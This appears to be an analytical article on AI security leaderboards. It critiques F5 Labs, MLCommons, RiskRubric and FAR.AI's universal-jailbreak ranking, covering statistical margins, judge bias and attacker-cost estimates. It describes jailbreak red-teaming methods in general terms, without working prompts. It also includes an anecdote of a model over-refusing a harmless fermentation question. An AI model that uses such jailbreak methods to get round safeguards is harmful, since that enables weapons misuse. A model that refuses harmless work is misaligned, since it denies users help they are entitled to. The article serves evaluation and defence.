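F5's own archive shows how unstable such small leads are. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 entered the CASI table together in November 2025, when Haiku led by 0.03 points. Sonnet led in December and January, Haiku in March, Sonnet in April and Haiku again in May, according to the scores in F5 Labs' tables and commentary. Sonnet's largest lead was 2.01 points and Haiku's was 0.45.

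A reasonable rule of thumb is therefore to treat models less than two points apart as tied. The last column of the table below applies that rule to F5's top ten.

| Printed rank | Model | CASI | RTP | Ranks it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.00 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.61 | 0.74 | 2 to 5 |
| 3 | Grok 4.7 High | 93.31 | 0.75 | 2 to 9 |
| 4 | GPT-5.4 | 93.21 | 0.63 | 2 to 9 |
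| 5 | Claude Opus 5 | 93.05 | 0.76 | 2 to 9 |
| 6 | Qwen 3.8-Max | 92.31 | 0.71 | 3 to 9 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort | 92.30 | 0.77 | 3 to 9 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 5.5 Reasoning | 92.00 | 0.78 | 3 to 9 |
| 9 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.78 | 0.77 | 3 to 9 |
| 10 | GPT-6 Luna | 89.15 | 0.69 | 10 or lower |

First place looks secure, at least within this edition, but the order from third to ninth means very little. F5's front page still shows only the top five models and their CASI scores. Grok and GPT-5.4 are on that list, and Qwen misses it by less than a point.

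### Zero failures

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page lists only 100 requests, and an imperfect model could easily handle all of them safely.

The possible failure rate behind a clean result is easy to work out. As with repeated tries at one request, *n* independent attacks that each succeed with probability *p* will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the more surprising a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *p* that would produce the result less than 5% of the time, so the limit is where

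(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

| Attacks, all of which failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

(The shortcut gives 30% for ten attacks, because *p* is no longer small. The 26% comes from the exact formula.)

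Even at a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made a million attempts of the same kind would succeed about 3,000 times. A model with no recorded failures is also not necessarily more secure than one with a few. If Alder resisted all 100 attacks and Birch resisted 98, a table would rank Alder first. But if two equally secure models had two failures between them, both would fall on the same model about half the time.

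Rounding can also make a score look perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1.00 on Anthropic Red Team, which has 995 items according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* page. The model could have failed up to four of them outright and still have a score that rounds to 1.00 at two decimal places.

The rule of three assumes that the attacks are independent, which they seldom are in security tests. Suppose a publisher writes ten attack templates and rewords each one 100 times. If all the versions of a template succeed or fail together, the publisher has effectively run ten trials, and the limit is 26% instead of 0.3%. A correlation of only 0.1 between versions of the same template would make the 1,000 attacks only as informative as about 92 independent ones and raise the limit to around 3%.

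This also affects the margins for F5's table. CalypsoAI generated 10,000 prompts in August 2025 using agents that worked from a shortlist of 20 new kinds of attack, so margins that treat the prompts as separate trials are probably too narrow.

Independence can fail in other ways. If a model is set to give nearly the same reply every time, 1,000 refusals of the same prompt are hardly more informative than one. A developer may also notice the test and block the tester's account, after which every attack fails. Even when trials are independent, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. GLM-5.2 resisted all of CAISI's public static attacks but not the ones tailored to it. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, rightly claims only that the leaderboard's two strongest models held up against the attacks its testers tried.

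### Grades

A publisher can avoid spurious precision by sorting models into grades. MLCommons uses five in its jailbreak benchmark: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor. It defines most of them relative to a reference system. "Very Good", for example, means somewhat better than the reference. The boundaries are 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, with lower scores better. The last three match 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times a reference score of about 15.4%.

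Grading against a reference shows whether a system is good by current standards, which is often what a buyer wants to know, but it doesn't show whether the system is good enough. A system can do badly on more than a fifth of the test and still earn a "Good". And if MLCommons later adopted a stronger reference, a system's grade could fall even though the system hadn't changed.

Grades also exaggerate small differences near a boundary and hide large ones elsewhere. Systems at 7.6% and 7.8% get different grades, while those at 7.8% and 23.0% get the same one. This makes MLCommons' main finding hard to interpret. Of the 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade under jailbreak attack than on plain harmful requests, with 29 falling by one grade and six by two. A fall from "Good" to "Fair" could mean a change from 23.0% to 23.2% or from 7.8% to 46.2%. The four systems that kept their grade could have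 become up to three times worse without leaving the "Good" band. The direction of the result is convincing, since no system did better under attack, but the number of grades lost is a poor measure of how much security was lost.

RiskRubric's overall letter grade combines more varied qualities, from security to a model's reputation, and Sima doesn't say how it weights the six areas. If it weights them equally, a model with an F for security and five As would average 3.3 on the usual school scale (A = 4, F = 0), or about a B+. RiskRubric also rates each area separately, so a buyer who looks past the overall grade would see the F.

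Its grades probably have wide margins too. At launch, RiskRubric promised at least 200 adversarial prompts per model. If attacks succeeded on 10% of 200 independent prompts, the margin would be about four percentage points either way. If the boundary between A and B were 10%, to take a hypothetical figure, a model with a true rate of 9% would get a B about three times in ten. With monthly testing, its grade could change several times a year by chance alone.

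### What naming the systems adds

MLCommons' results label the systems "De-Identified System 1" through "De-Identified System 39", and the consortium's February 2026 release didn't supply their names. Regulators and researchers can still learn from the anonymous results that jailbreaks weaken nearly every system tested, and a developer that knows its own result could compare itself with the others. But a buyer can't use them to choose or avoid a product.

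Naming the models also makes a result easier to check. Another laboratory can test GPT-5 and object if it gets a very different score, which it couldn't do for a model listed only as "System 17". Named results also give a developer a commercial reason to fix what the test found, which is probably their greatest benefit to people who never read the table.

Publishers that name the systems they rank risk losing developers' cooperation. A developer that expects a bad result may withhold early access, refuse to help with settings, or threaten legal action, as the antivirus firms' disputes showed. MLCommons says it tested publicly available systems, so it may not have needed much help from developers, but as an industry consortium it does need to keep its members. Anonymity is easier to defend for a draft like version 0.5, whose method might still contain errors that would unfairly damage a developer's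 reputation.

Letting each developer decide whether to be named would be a poor compromise, because only those with good results would agree. It would be better to name them all, after giving them a chance to correct factual errors.

### Top tens, dates and changes of method

The public table in F5's July 2026 report shows ten of the 55 models. The score needed to reach the top ten varies widely between months. The tenth-highest score was 64.33 in June and 89.79 in August.

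A model's absence from the list also doesn't prove that it scored badly. F5's May commentary gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 98.43 for April, which would have put it first that month, but the April table doesn't include it. F5 may have removed it because a newer version existed. Claude Sonnet 5 led the table for attacks on agents in July with 98.26, then disappeared from it in August, when the top score was 92.33. The August table doesn't show whether its score dropped sharply or F5 left it out.

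F5's trend chart is even more selective, because it shows only each company's best model in the top ten. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) reports that one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 1.28 on CASI while a slightly larger one scored 80. A single line for Qwen would omit the low score. A company that releases many models also has more chances to get a high score by luck.

A score may be older than the date on its table. In the agent table, Microsoft's Phi-4 scores exactly 87.34 in every edition from July 2025 to June 2026. The tests use attackers that adapt to the model, so twelve separate tests would be very unlikely to give the same score to two decimal places. F5 almost certainly tested Phi-4 once and carried the result forward. This is a sensible way to save money, but every edition has a new "updated" date and doesn't mark the score as old. F5 Labs (2026) announced in February 2026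 that a new attack now contributed to both of its scores, but Phi-4's agent score didn't change.

The archived tables aren't fully reliable either. The CASI table for February 2026 is identical to April's. The February announcement says MiniMax M2 had entered the top ten, but the archived table lists MiniMax M2.5. Somebody probably pasted in the wrong table by accident. The mistake favours nobody in particular, but anyone using the archive to compare February with April would wrongly conclude that there had been no progress.

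Changes in the test itself have larger effects. Four models appear in all of F5's CASI tables from May to August 2026:

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

All four fell in June and recovered in August. F5's June commentary describes this as movement in the models, with Anthropic's "softening" and Alibaba's in steep decline. In *The authority trap*, F5 explains such swings by saying that companies can change system prompts and filters without renaming a model. That happens and may explain some of the changes, but three competing companies are unlikely to have weakened and then repaired their models in the same months. Qwen3.5-397B is also an open-weight model, so its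 weights don't change after release, although a hosting service could add filters. A harder set of attacks in June and July, or a change in the scoring, is a much simpler explanation.

Between July and August, Grok 4.3's score rose from 16.25 to 70.28 and GLM-5.2's from 46.58 to 74.65, cutting GLM-5.2's lead from about 30 points to about four. F5 Labs (2026) mentions no change of method in its August note. A company that rejected Grok 4.3 in July because of its score would want to know whether xAI had improved the model or F5 had changed the test.

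Headlines are usually less cautious than the tables they summarize. In November 2025, F5's summary credited Claude Haiku 4.5 with "perfect security" for a score of 95.89. The August 2026 note is better because it reports Claude Fable 5's top score and immediately adds that the lead is smaller than it looks, with two other Claude models within about 0.6 points.

### A better display

Most of these problems are easy to fix. A publisher can print a margin of error next to each score and give tied models the same rank. F5's table would then list Claude Sonnet 5 first, followed by a group of eight models that can't be reliably ordered from the test results, and then GPT-6 Luna. Alder and Birch should be ranked as tied, because with 20 attacks each, their five-point gap has a margin of error of about 31 points.

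Results for each attack family belong in the same table, not in an appendix or a paid product, so that buyers can apply their own weights. Each score should have its own test date and exact model version, and the publisher should keep a dated log of every change to the attacks, the judge, the scoring or the list of eligible models. CalypsoAI was right to number its editions and ask readers to cite the number. When the test changes, the publisher should run the old and new versions on the same models at least once, so that readers can see how much the change in the test affected the scores.

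A fixed open-weight model can do a similar job in every edition if the publisher runs the same file with the same settings. Phi-4's CASI fell from 82.47 in May 2025 to 76.20 in December. If F5 ran it the same way throughout, the test became about six points harder for that model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by about eight points over the same period, so its drop is weak evidence that it became much less secure. One fixed model isn't enough, because a new attack may work well on Phi-4 and hardly at all on Claude. Five or six models from different developers would be safer.

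Publishers have some reason to resist all this. A table with eight models tied for second place makes a dull headline, and a monthly table whose order seldom changes gives readers little reason to come back. A non-profit that wants attention for its work has the same incentive, even if it sells no guardrails and owns no shares in a developer.

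## The FAR.AI leaderboard of July 2026 examined

On 29 July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published a ranking of four closed models by how hard it was to find a universal jailbreak for each. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and hundreds for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and for Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. It explains its method in much more detail than F5 does, so outsiders can check many of its choices. Most objections do not change the order of the models, but the size of the gap in dollars is much less certain than it appears from the headlines.

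### The requests, the attacks and the filter

FAR.AI used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful purpose openly, and the other half omit it and ask for technical details with little or no legitimate use. FAR.AI generated most of them with a DeepSeek model it had jailbroken, and two outside experts then rated each technical request. The experts agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure may also have a use in industry or teaching.

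FAR.AI sent each of its 360 requests to each model ten times without any attack. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Plain prompts succeeded far more often in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. FAR.AI's requests are a much better basis for measuring jailbreaks because the models nearly always refuse them when there is no attack.

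The attacks combine more than 60 building blocks, most of them already public. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. All of them are static. Some include a second message, but FAR.AI wrote it in advance.

Running every attack on every request would have taken more than two million replies from the four models, so FAR.AI filtered the attacks in three stages:

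1. It tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if at least four worked.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests per domain and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 54 of them, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak.

The filter probably discarded few good attacks, because an attack that works 75% of the time would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

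| Universal jailbreaks found | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |

News coverage mostly used the totals, which add the two pools. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gave the same totals but confusingly added that expert attacks "raised those counts to 385 and 231", which are the figures for the expert pool alone.

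The totals depend on the size of each attack pool as well as on the models. The expert pool was half as large as the random one, yet it produced six times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok and 13 times as many for Gemini. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random pool, but only 1.7 times as many in the expert pool. A different mix of random and expert attacks would have changed the ratio between their totals, though Grok would still have come last.

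The totals also don't show that the four models tied in biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of them. This is hard to reconcile with its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which said $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, discussed the biology result in an interview. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he thinks developers began with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and because the line between harmful and harmless questions is clearer there than in chemistry.

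### Where the dollar figures come from

FAR.AI's headline measure is what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. Appendix B of its technical report describes how to estimate this for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and works through the candidate attacks in random order. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four. Otherwise, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests in total, and stops at the first candidate that passes. FAR.AI chose 103 because it is about the smallest sample that can reliably distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

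The expected cost is then roughly:

cost = price per try × tries per candidate × candidates tried before one passes

Suppose each try costs 10 cents, the attacker makes 12 tries per candidate on average, and one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak. The attacker will spend about $60 to find one. FAR.AI raises the estimate if the successful attacks are minor variations on one idea, since the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find. If the successes in this example were similar enough to count as half as many, the estimate would double to $120.

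The formula gives no finite cost when every attack fails, so FAR.AI uses the rule of three. If all 1,500 candidates failed, the true share of universal jailbreaks among such attacks could still be as high as three in 1,500, so an attacker would have to try at least 500 candidates on average. FAR.AI converts this into a lower bound on cost of about $14,200.

That bound depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If it had tried 3,000 and all had failed, the bound would have roughly doubled without any change to Claude or GPT. The bound is also an average, so a lucky attacker could spend less, although FAR.AI describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. For example, if one candidate attack in 500 works, an attacker has about an 18% chance of finding one in the first 100.

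FAR.AI also estimates the cost for an attacker who skips the short screen and gives every candidate the full test. The table compares both estimates, which are medians over the five domains, with the headline figures.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | $58 | $278 | Above $14,200 |
| Attacker who screens first | $164 | $393 | Above $14,200 |
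| Attacker who fully tests every candidate | $925 | $3,300 | Above $14,200 |

The headline figures don't match the costs for either attacker. The launch post lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but the appendix puts it at $206 for an attacker who screens, more than any other domain except biology. Gemini's cheapest domain in the appendix costs $307, slightly more than the "under $300" in the announcement. The headline figures probably come from a simpler measure that FAR.AI also reports, its total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI notes that this average is a poor guide to an attacker's costs, because an attacker may need only one jailbreak.

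If that is right, the "more than a hundredfold" gap is between an average for Grok and a bound from a different calculation for Claude and GPT. By the appendix's figures, the bound is about 87 times Grok's cost for the attacker who screens, but only 15 times for the one who doesn't. The ratios for Gemini are 36 and 4.

The larger ratios may still be too high. Screening cuts the estimated cost of breaking Gemini's chemical safeguards from about $3,300 to $307, because most candidates fail the screen and never reach the full test. It should save at least as much against Claude Fable 5, where presumably almost every candidate fails the screen. Yet FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound for both attackers and every model, even though developers charge different prices.

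The printed formula doesn't produce this. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who fully tests 500 candidates, each try costs about 28 cents. The attacker who screens needs only about 8/103 as many tries, which would cost about $1,100. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who screens, each try costs about $3.55, which seems too much for one reply. FAR.AI may have meant the figure as a rough ceiling for both. But a bound of $1,100 would guarantee only that attacking the top two models costs about seven times as much as attacking Grok and three times as much as attacking Gemini. The true gap could be far larger, since nobody knows what a working attack on the top two would cost.

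FAR.AI tested its estimate by moving the bar for a universal jailbreak between 60% and 90%, and by changing the length of the screen. In both tests, Grok stayed the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini and then the other two models. This is good evidence for that order, but weaker evidence for the dollar amounts, which also depend on developers' prices. If a developer doubled its prices, its model would look twice as expensive to break even if its safeguards hadn't changed.

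### Choices that could have changed the order

Grok or Gemini would belong above the top two models only if a flaw in the method had created hundreds of false jailbreaks for the bottom two or hidden many real ones for the top two.

The judge is an obvious possible source of bias because it is GPT-5.4-mini, made by OpenAI, whose model tied for first. It scores each reply on whether the reply complies, whether it addresses the actual request, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contains. An attack counts as successful only if the reply passes all three tests. To check the judge, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. After a review of disagreements, the judge matched their labels 89% of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

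False alarms can't explain the results for Grok and Gemini, the bottom two models. The judge wrongly counted 4.6% of failed attacks on Gemini as successes, its highest such error rate for any model. At that rate, an attack that never worked would score about three out of 72, far short of the 54 it needs. Any successes the judge missed would have made Grok and Gemini look more secure than they are.

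A judge that was lenient towards OpenAI could have hidden jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI says the judge's error rates show no sign of a bias that would affect the comparison. It had people review 100 random replies from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7, and they found no successful attacks in either set. The judge had flagged two of the GPT-5.5 replies and none of Claude's, so its errors in this sample counted against OpenAI.

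This is reassuring but incomplete. Neither set contained a successful attack, so FAR.AI couldn't measure how often the judge misses them for these developers. In the first round of labelling, people had counted five of the GPT-5.5 replies as successful attacks, and the judge had missed all five. Reviewers who didn't know the earlier verdicts then reclassified all five as failed attacks. This blind review was sensible, but it covered only the replies on which people and the judge disagreed, so it could raise the judge's agreement with people but not lower it. Both models are also older than the ones in the ranking, as is Grok 4.3, which FAR.AI used in place of Grok 4.5. Having people label a sample of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol replies to the most promising attacks would resolve most of these doubts.

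The judge's misses may matter more to the tie in biology. It missed 20 of 60 successful attacks. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67% on average and usually fall short of the threshold. Some universal jailbreaks may therefore have gone uncounted. But the miss rate for a strong attack could be quite different, because FAR.AI deliberately sampled about as many flagged as unflagged replies from Grok and Gemini. Filters are the other likely explanation for the tie, since every developer's service blocked at least 80% of the undisguised biology requests before the model generated a reply.

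FAR.AI ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning in the first stage, but Grok and Gemini at high reasoning throughout. FAR.AI argues that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this put the top two at a disadvantage. Cisco's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast support that argument, since turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that reasoning was off by default in that model, which left many customers with the weaker version. By testing Grok 4.5 at its highest setting, FAR.AI may have overstated the protection Grok's customers get.

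The limits on reply length also differed. The top two models, Claude and GPT, had a limit of 128,000 tokens (pieces of words), while Grok 4.5 had 30,000 and Gemini 8,192. A short limit could cut off a harmful reply and make Gemini look safer, but FAR.AI found possible cuts in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and those replies still contained enough for the judge to assess. Neither difference helps to explain why Claude and GPT won, but FAR.AI's claim in the press release that it tested the models "under identical conditions" isn't quite accurate.

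Relying on one red-teamer for all 500 expert attacks looks riskier. People tend to reuse what has worked for them, and someone who had spent a year breaking Gemini might write attacks that suit Gemini's weaknesses. The random pool is a good answer to this concern, because it produced the same ranking without that person's judgement. But it doesn't remove the influence of whoever chose the building blocks, since both pools use the same ones.

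#### Adaptive attacks

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because the search for them has to run separately against each model, which would cost too much over so many attacks and requests. It acknowledges that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The results therefore probably overstate the security of Claude and GPT more than that of the other two.

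The zeros in FAR.AI's table mean only that its 1,500 attacks failed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leaderboard's winners, to help with cyberattacks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on an interview with Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards.

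Adaptive attacks would still be unlikely to reverse the order. An attacker who adapts can start with the static attacks that already work on Grok and Gemini, so those models would still have the weaknesses FAR.AI found. In Cisco's adaptive tests, the Claude models and GPT-5.4 also did much better than Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Adaptive attacks could more easily narrow the gap, or separate Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which tied under the static attacks.

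#### The Minimal Standard

The most difficult objection concerns the standard itself. FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines attacks that any frontier model should withstand. A standard of this kind is needed. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

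But FAR.AI built its standard only from defences that developers already use. Its technical report credits the most robust ones to more than a year of work on layered defences, and cites Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. Those two companies were likely to do well on a test of attacks that existing defences can stop. The standard would exclude an attack that worked on every model because nobody had a defence yet, and such an attack might have made the top two look worse.

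FAR.AI answers that the standard is a minimum. A model that fails it lacks protection that other companies have shown to be possible, and a model that passes may still be insecure. This answer is convincing for Grok and Gemini, because it's fair to expect a company to stop an attack that its competitors already stop. It is less convincing as a defence of ranking models from least to most secure, since many readers will treat first place as a certificate of security even if FAR.AI repeatedly tells them otherwise.

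A more demanding test would be to collect attacks that broke each model and try them on the others, as Gray Swan did after its prompt injection competition. If attacks that broke Claude Fable 5 also worked on the other three models, its lead would look less dependent on FAR.AI's choice of attacks.

#### Refusals and the value of the answers

The leaderboard measures only security, so it doesn't penalize a model for refusing harmless questions. Claude Fable 5's service correctly blocked all the undisguised requests before the model generated anything. But Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classified the question as biology and switched him to a weaker model. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but if it is common, a ranking that combined security with usefulness could put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude.

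FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model less capable, and The Cognitive Revolution describes one study in which accuracy fell by as much as 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found that the effect had almost disappeared in newer models. FAR.AI argues that the difference in jailbreak counts is too large for incorrect answers to change the comparison, which is probably true. Still, without that check, readers shouldn't assume that each of the 448 jailbreaks produced instructions for a working weapon.

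### Ties to the ranked developers

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard independent. FAR.AI doesn't develop a competing model, but it works with companies that do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many frontier developers and has personal contacts at others. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI describes its red teaming of GPT-5 and says its work led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. Gleave used to work at Google DeepMind and sits on the board of METR, which also tests models for developers.

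The usual worry about such work is that a tester will go easy on a company to keep its access. The work can also affect scores without favouritism, because a developer that has already fixed what FAR.AI found will do better if the leaderboard later uses similar attacks. OpenAI had the opportunity to make such fixes with GPT-5, a predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol. The fixes benefit its customers, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score may overstate how well it resists attacks that FAR.AI wouldn't think of. Most of the attacks' building blocks are public, so Google and SpaceXAI could also have prepared for them.

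The results don't closely follow the known ties. OpenAI's model shared first place, but Google's came third, despite Gleave's former job there and the company's earlier cooperation. A publisher worried about access would also hesitate to report that Google's flagship model can be broken for under $300.

FAR.AI has raised over $30 million to expand its research. The amount matters less to its independence than whether any of the donors hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI or another ranked developer, and whether developers pay FAR.AI for its testing. Donors with shares in either of the winners would gain from this result even if they had no say in it.

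Gleave has also called the idea that AI companies can regulate themselves "nonsense", and he wants outside standards. This view doesn't favour any of the four models, but a dramatic gap supports the argument for regulation more than a modest one. That is a good reason to check the hundredfold figure more carefully than the ranking, and the figure is the weaker of the two.

### Disclosure, replies and headlines

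Before publication, FAR.AI sent its full findings to every company it had tested so they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards. The public report leaves out details that could help attackers. Governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version. Most readers therefore can't rerun the attacks, but enough qualified people can get the full version for a serious check to be possible.

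Companies respond differently to such findings. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer will treat a universal jailbreak as a top priority while another says fixing it isn't on its roadmap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google leaves jailbreaks out of its vulnerability disclosure programme because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. The two dispute this, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. SpaceXAI asks people to email such reports. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak this way in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automatic reply.

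OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for some jailbreaks but usually require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. This could distort the public record in favour of the two companies that lead FAR.AI's table. Researchers who break Claude under such an agreement may have to keep quiet about it, but little stops them from posting a jailbreak of Grok. FAR.AI's table avoids this bias because it counts the results of the same set of attacks on all four models.

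Of the two low-ranked companies, only Google commented when a journalist asked. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that the test is narrow, and FAR.AI says much the same. But he didn't dispute the count, and requests about chemical weapons and explosives are among those where severity matters most. SpaceXAI and OpenAI didn't reply. Anthropic said the findings reflected its sustained investment in safeguards.

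Some of the press coverage went well beyond the results. The title of Antipov (2026), *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов*, means "Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars". The $58 is FAR.AI's estimate for finding a jailbreak with its own tools, and it covers all the domains together. The appendix gives $136 for the radiological and nuclear domain, and FAR.AI didn't check whether any instructions would work. FAR.AI had warned in the press release that its figures weren't a price anyone would pay, but it opened its launch post by claiming that every frontier model "has a price to break", which invites readers to treat the figures as prices.

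### Other rankings and later editions

Other publishers' results only partly agree with FAR.AI's. F5 Labs gave GPT-5.5 a score of 65.35 in June, well down its table, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the same model. Both results can be right because F5's index covers common jailbreaks of many kinds, whereas FAR.AI tests only weapons and cyber misuse, where developers concentrate their filters. Many attacks can also succeed against a model some of the time without any single attack succeeding 75% of the time.

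0DIN's *LLM Rankings*, which scores models on exploits that researchers have validated, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 slightly behind Grok 4.20. Attacks succeeded in 492 of 1,385 tests (36%) against GPT-5.4 and 465 (34%) against Grok. That difference is within the margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the two are tied. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than both, with attacks succeeding in 18% of a somewhat larger set of tests. These models are older or smaller than the ones FAR.AI ranked. 0DIN's separate list of the most jailbroken model families over six months has Grok first and GPT fifth.

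The closest comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on 54 models. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI is again ahead of Google, but by a factor of about four. Gray Swan has a tie to OpenAI's board, so its tracker is not a fully independent check.

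The models rank differently on prompt injection, which FAR.AI didn't test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's tests, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. A company choosing a model to read its customers' emails would learn little from Google's third place in FAR.AI's table.

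FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release and to revise the Minimal Standard as attacks and defences improve. It also intends to add open-weight models, which it left out of the first edition while it worked out a fair standard for them. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team tries to break each leading open-weight model when it comes out, and has always succeeded within a few hours. So although Grok 4.5 is last of the four models in July's table, it is probably not the easiest capable model for an attacker to misuse. Developers have since released new models, including Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the July results can't show whether SpaceXAI has fixed the weaknesses or whether OpenAI has kept its lead.

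## How buyers and developers should read a published result

A published security score measures how well one version of a model resisted one set of attacks. A buyer has to check whether that version and those attacks match the planned use. The steps below begin with the threat model because it is quick to check and rules out the most published results. Some failures void a result, meaning the buyer should ignore it for this purchase, though another buyer might still find it useful. Other failures only make the result less certain.

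| Step | Reason | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the test's threat model with the planned use | A model can resist one kind of attacker and not another | Void |
| 2. Find out who paid and what the publisher sells | A stake shows which way the result may lean | Wider doubt |
| 3. Check the version, date and settings | The score describes only the configuration tested | Void if the buyer can't get that version, or if different settings could explain the gap between models; otherwise wider doubt |
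| 4. Find the number of tries and the judge | Either can change the order | Void if they differed between models; wider doubt if the publisher doesn't report them |
| 5. Read the results by attack family | An average can hide the family that matters | Void if most of the attacks are of another kind and there is no breakdown; otherwise wider doubt |
| 6. Look for margins of error and over-refusal | The gap may be chance, and a model can score well by refusing everything | Wider doubt |
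| 7. Find a second publisher with different interests | Two such publishers are less likely to err in the same direction | Wider doubt |

### A firm choosing an email assistant

Suppose an insurance broker is choosing between Alder and Birch for an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their policies and sends replies. The likely attacker is a fraudster who emails the assistant hoping to get another customer's details. The fraudster sees only the replies but can send as many emails as they like.

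FAR.AI's leaderboard fails the broker's first check, because its attackers are users who want help with weapons or hacking. The content they ask for is itself forbidden, so a developer can train a filter to look for chemistry or malware however the user phrases the request. A customer might routinely email "please send my March statement to this address", but a stranger could send the same words to steal the statement. The email contains nothing for such a filter to catch, so the model has to work out who is entitled to give the instruction.

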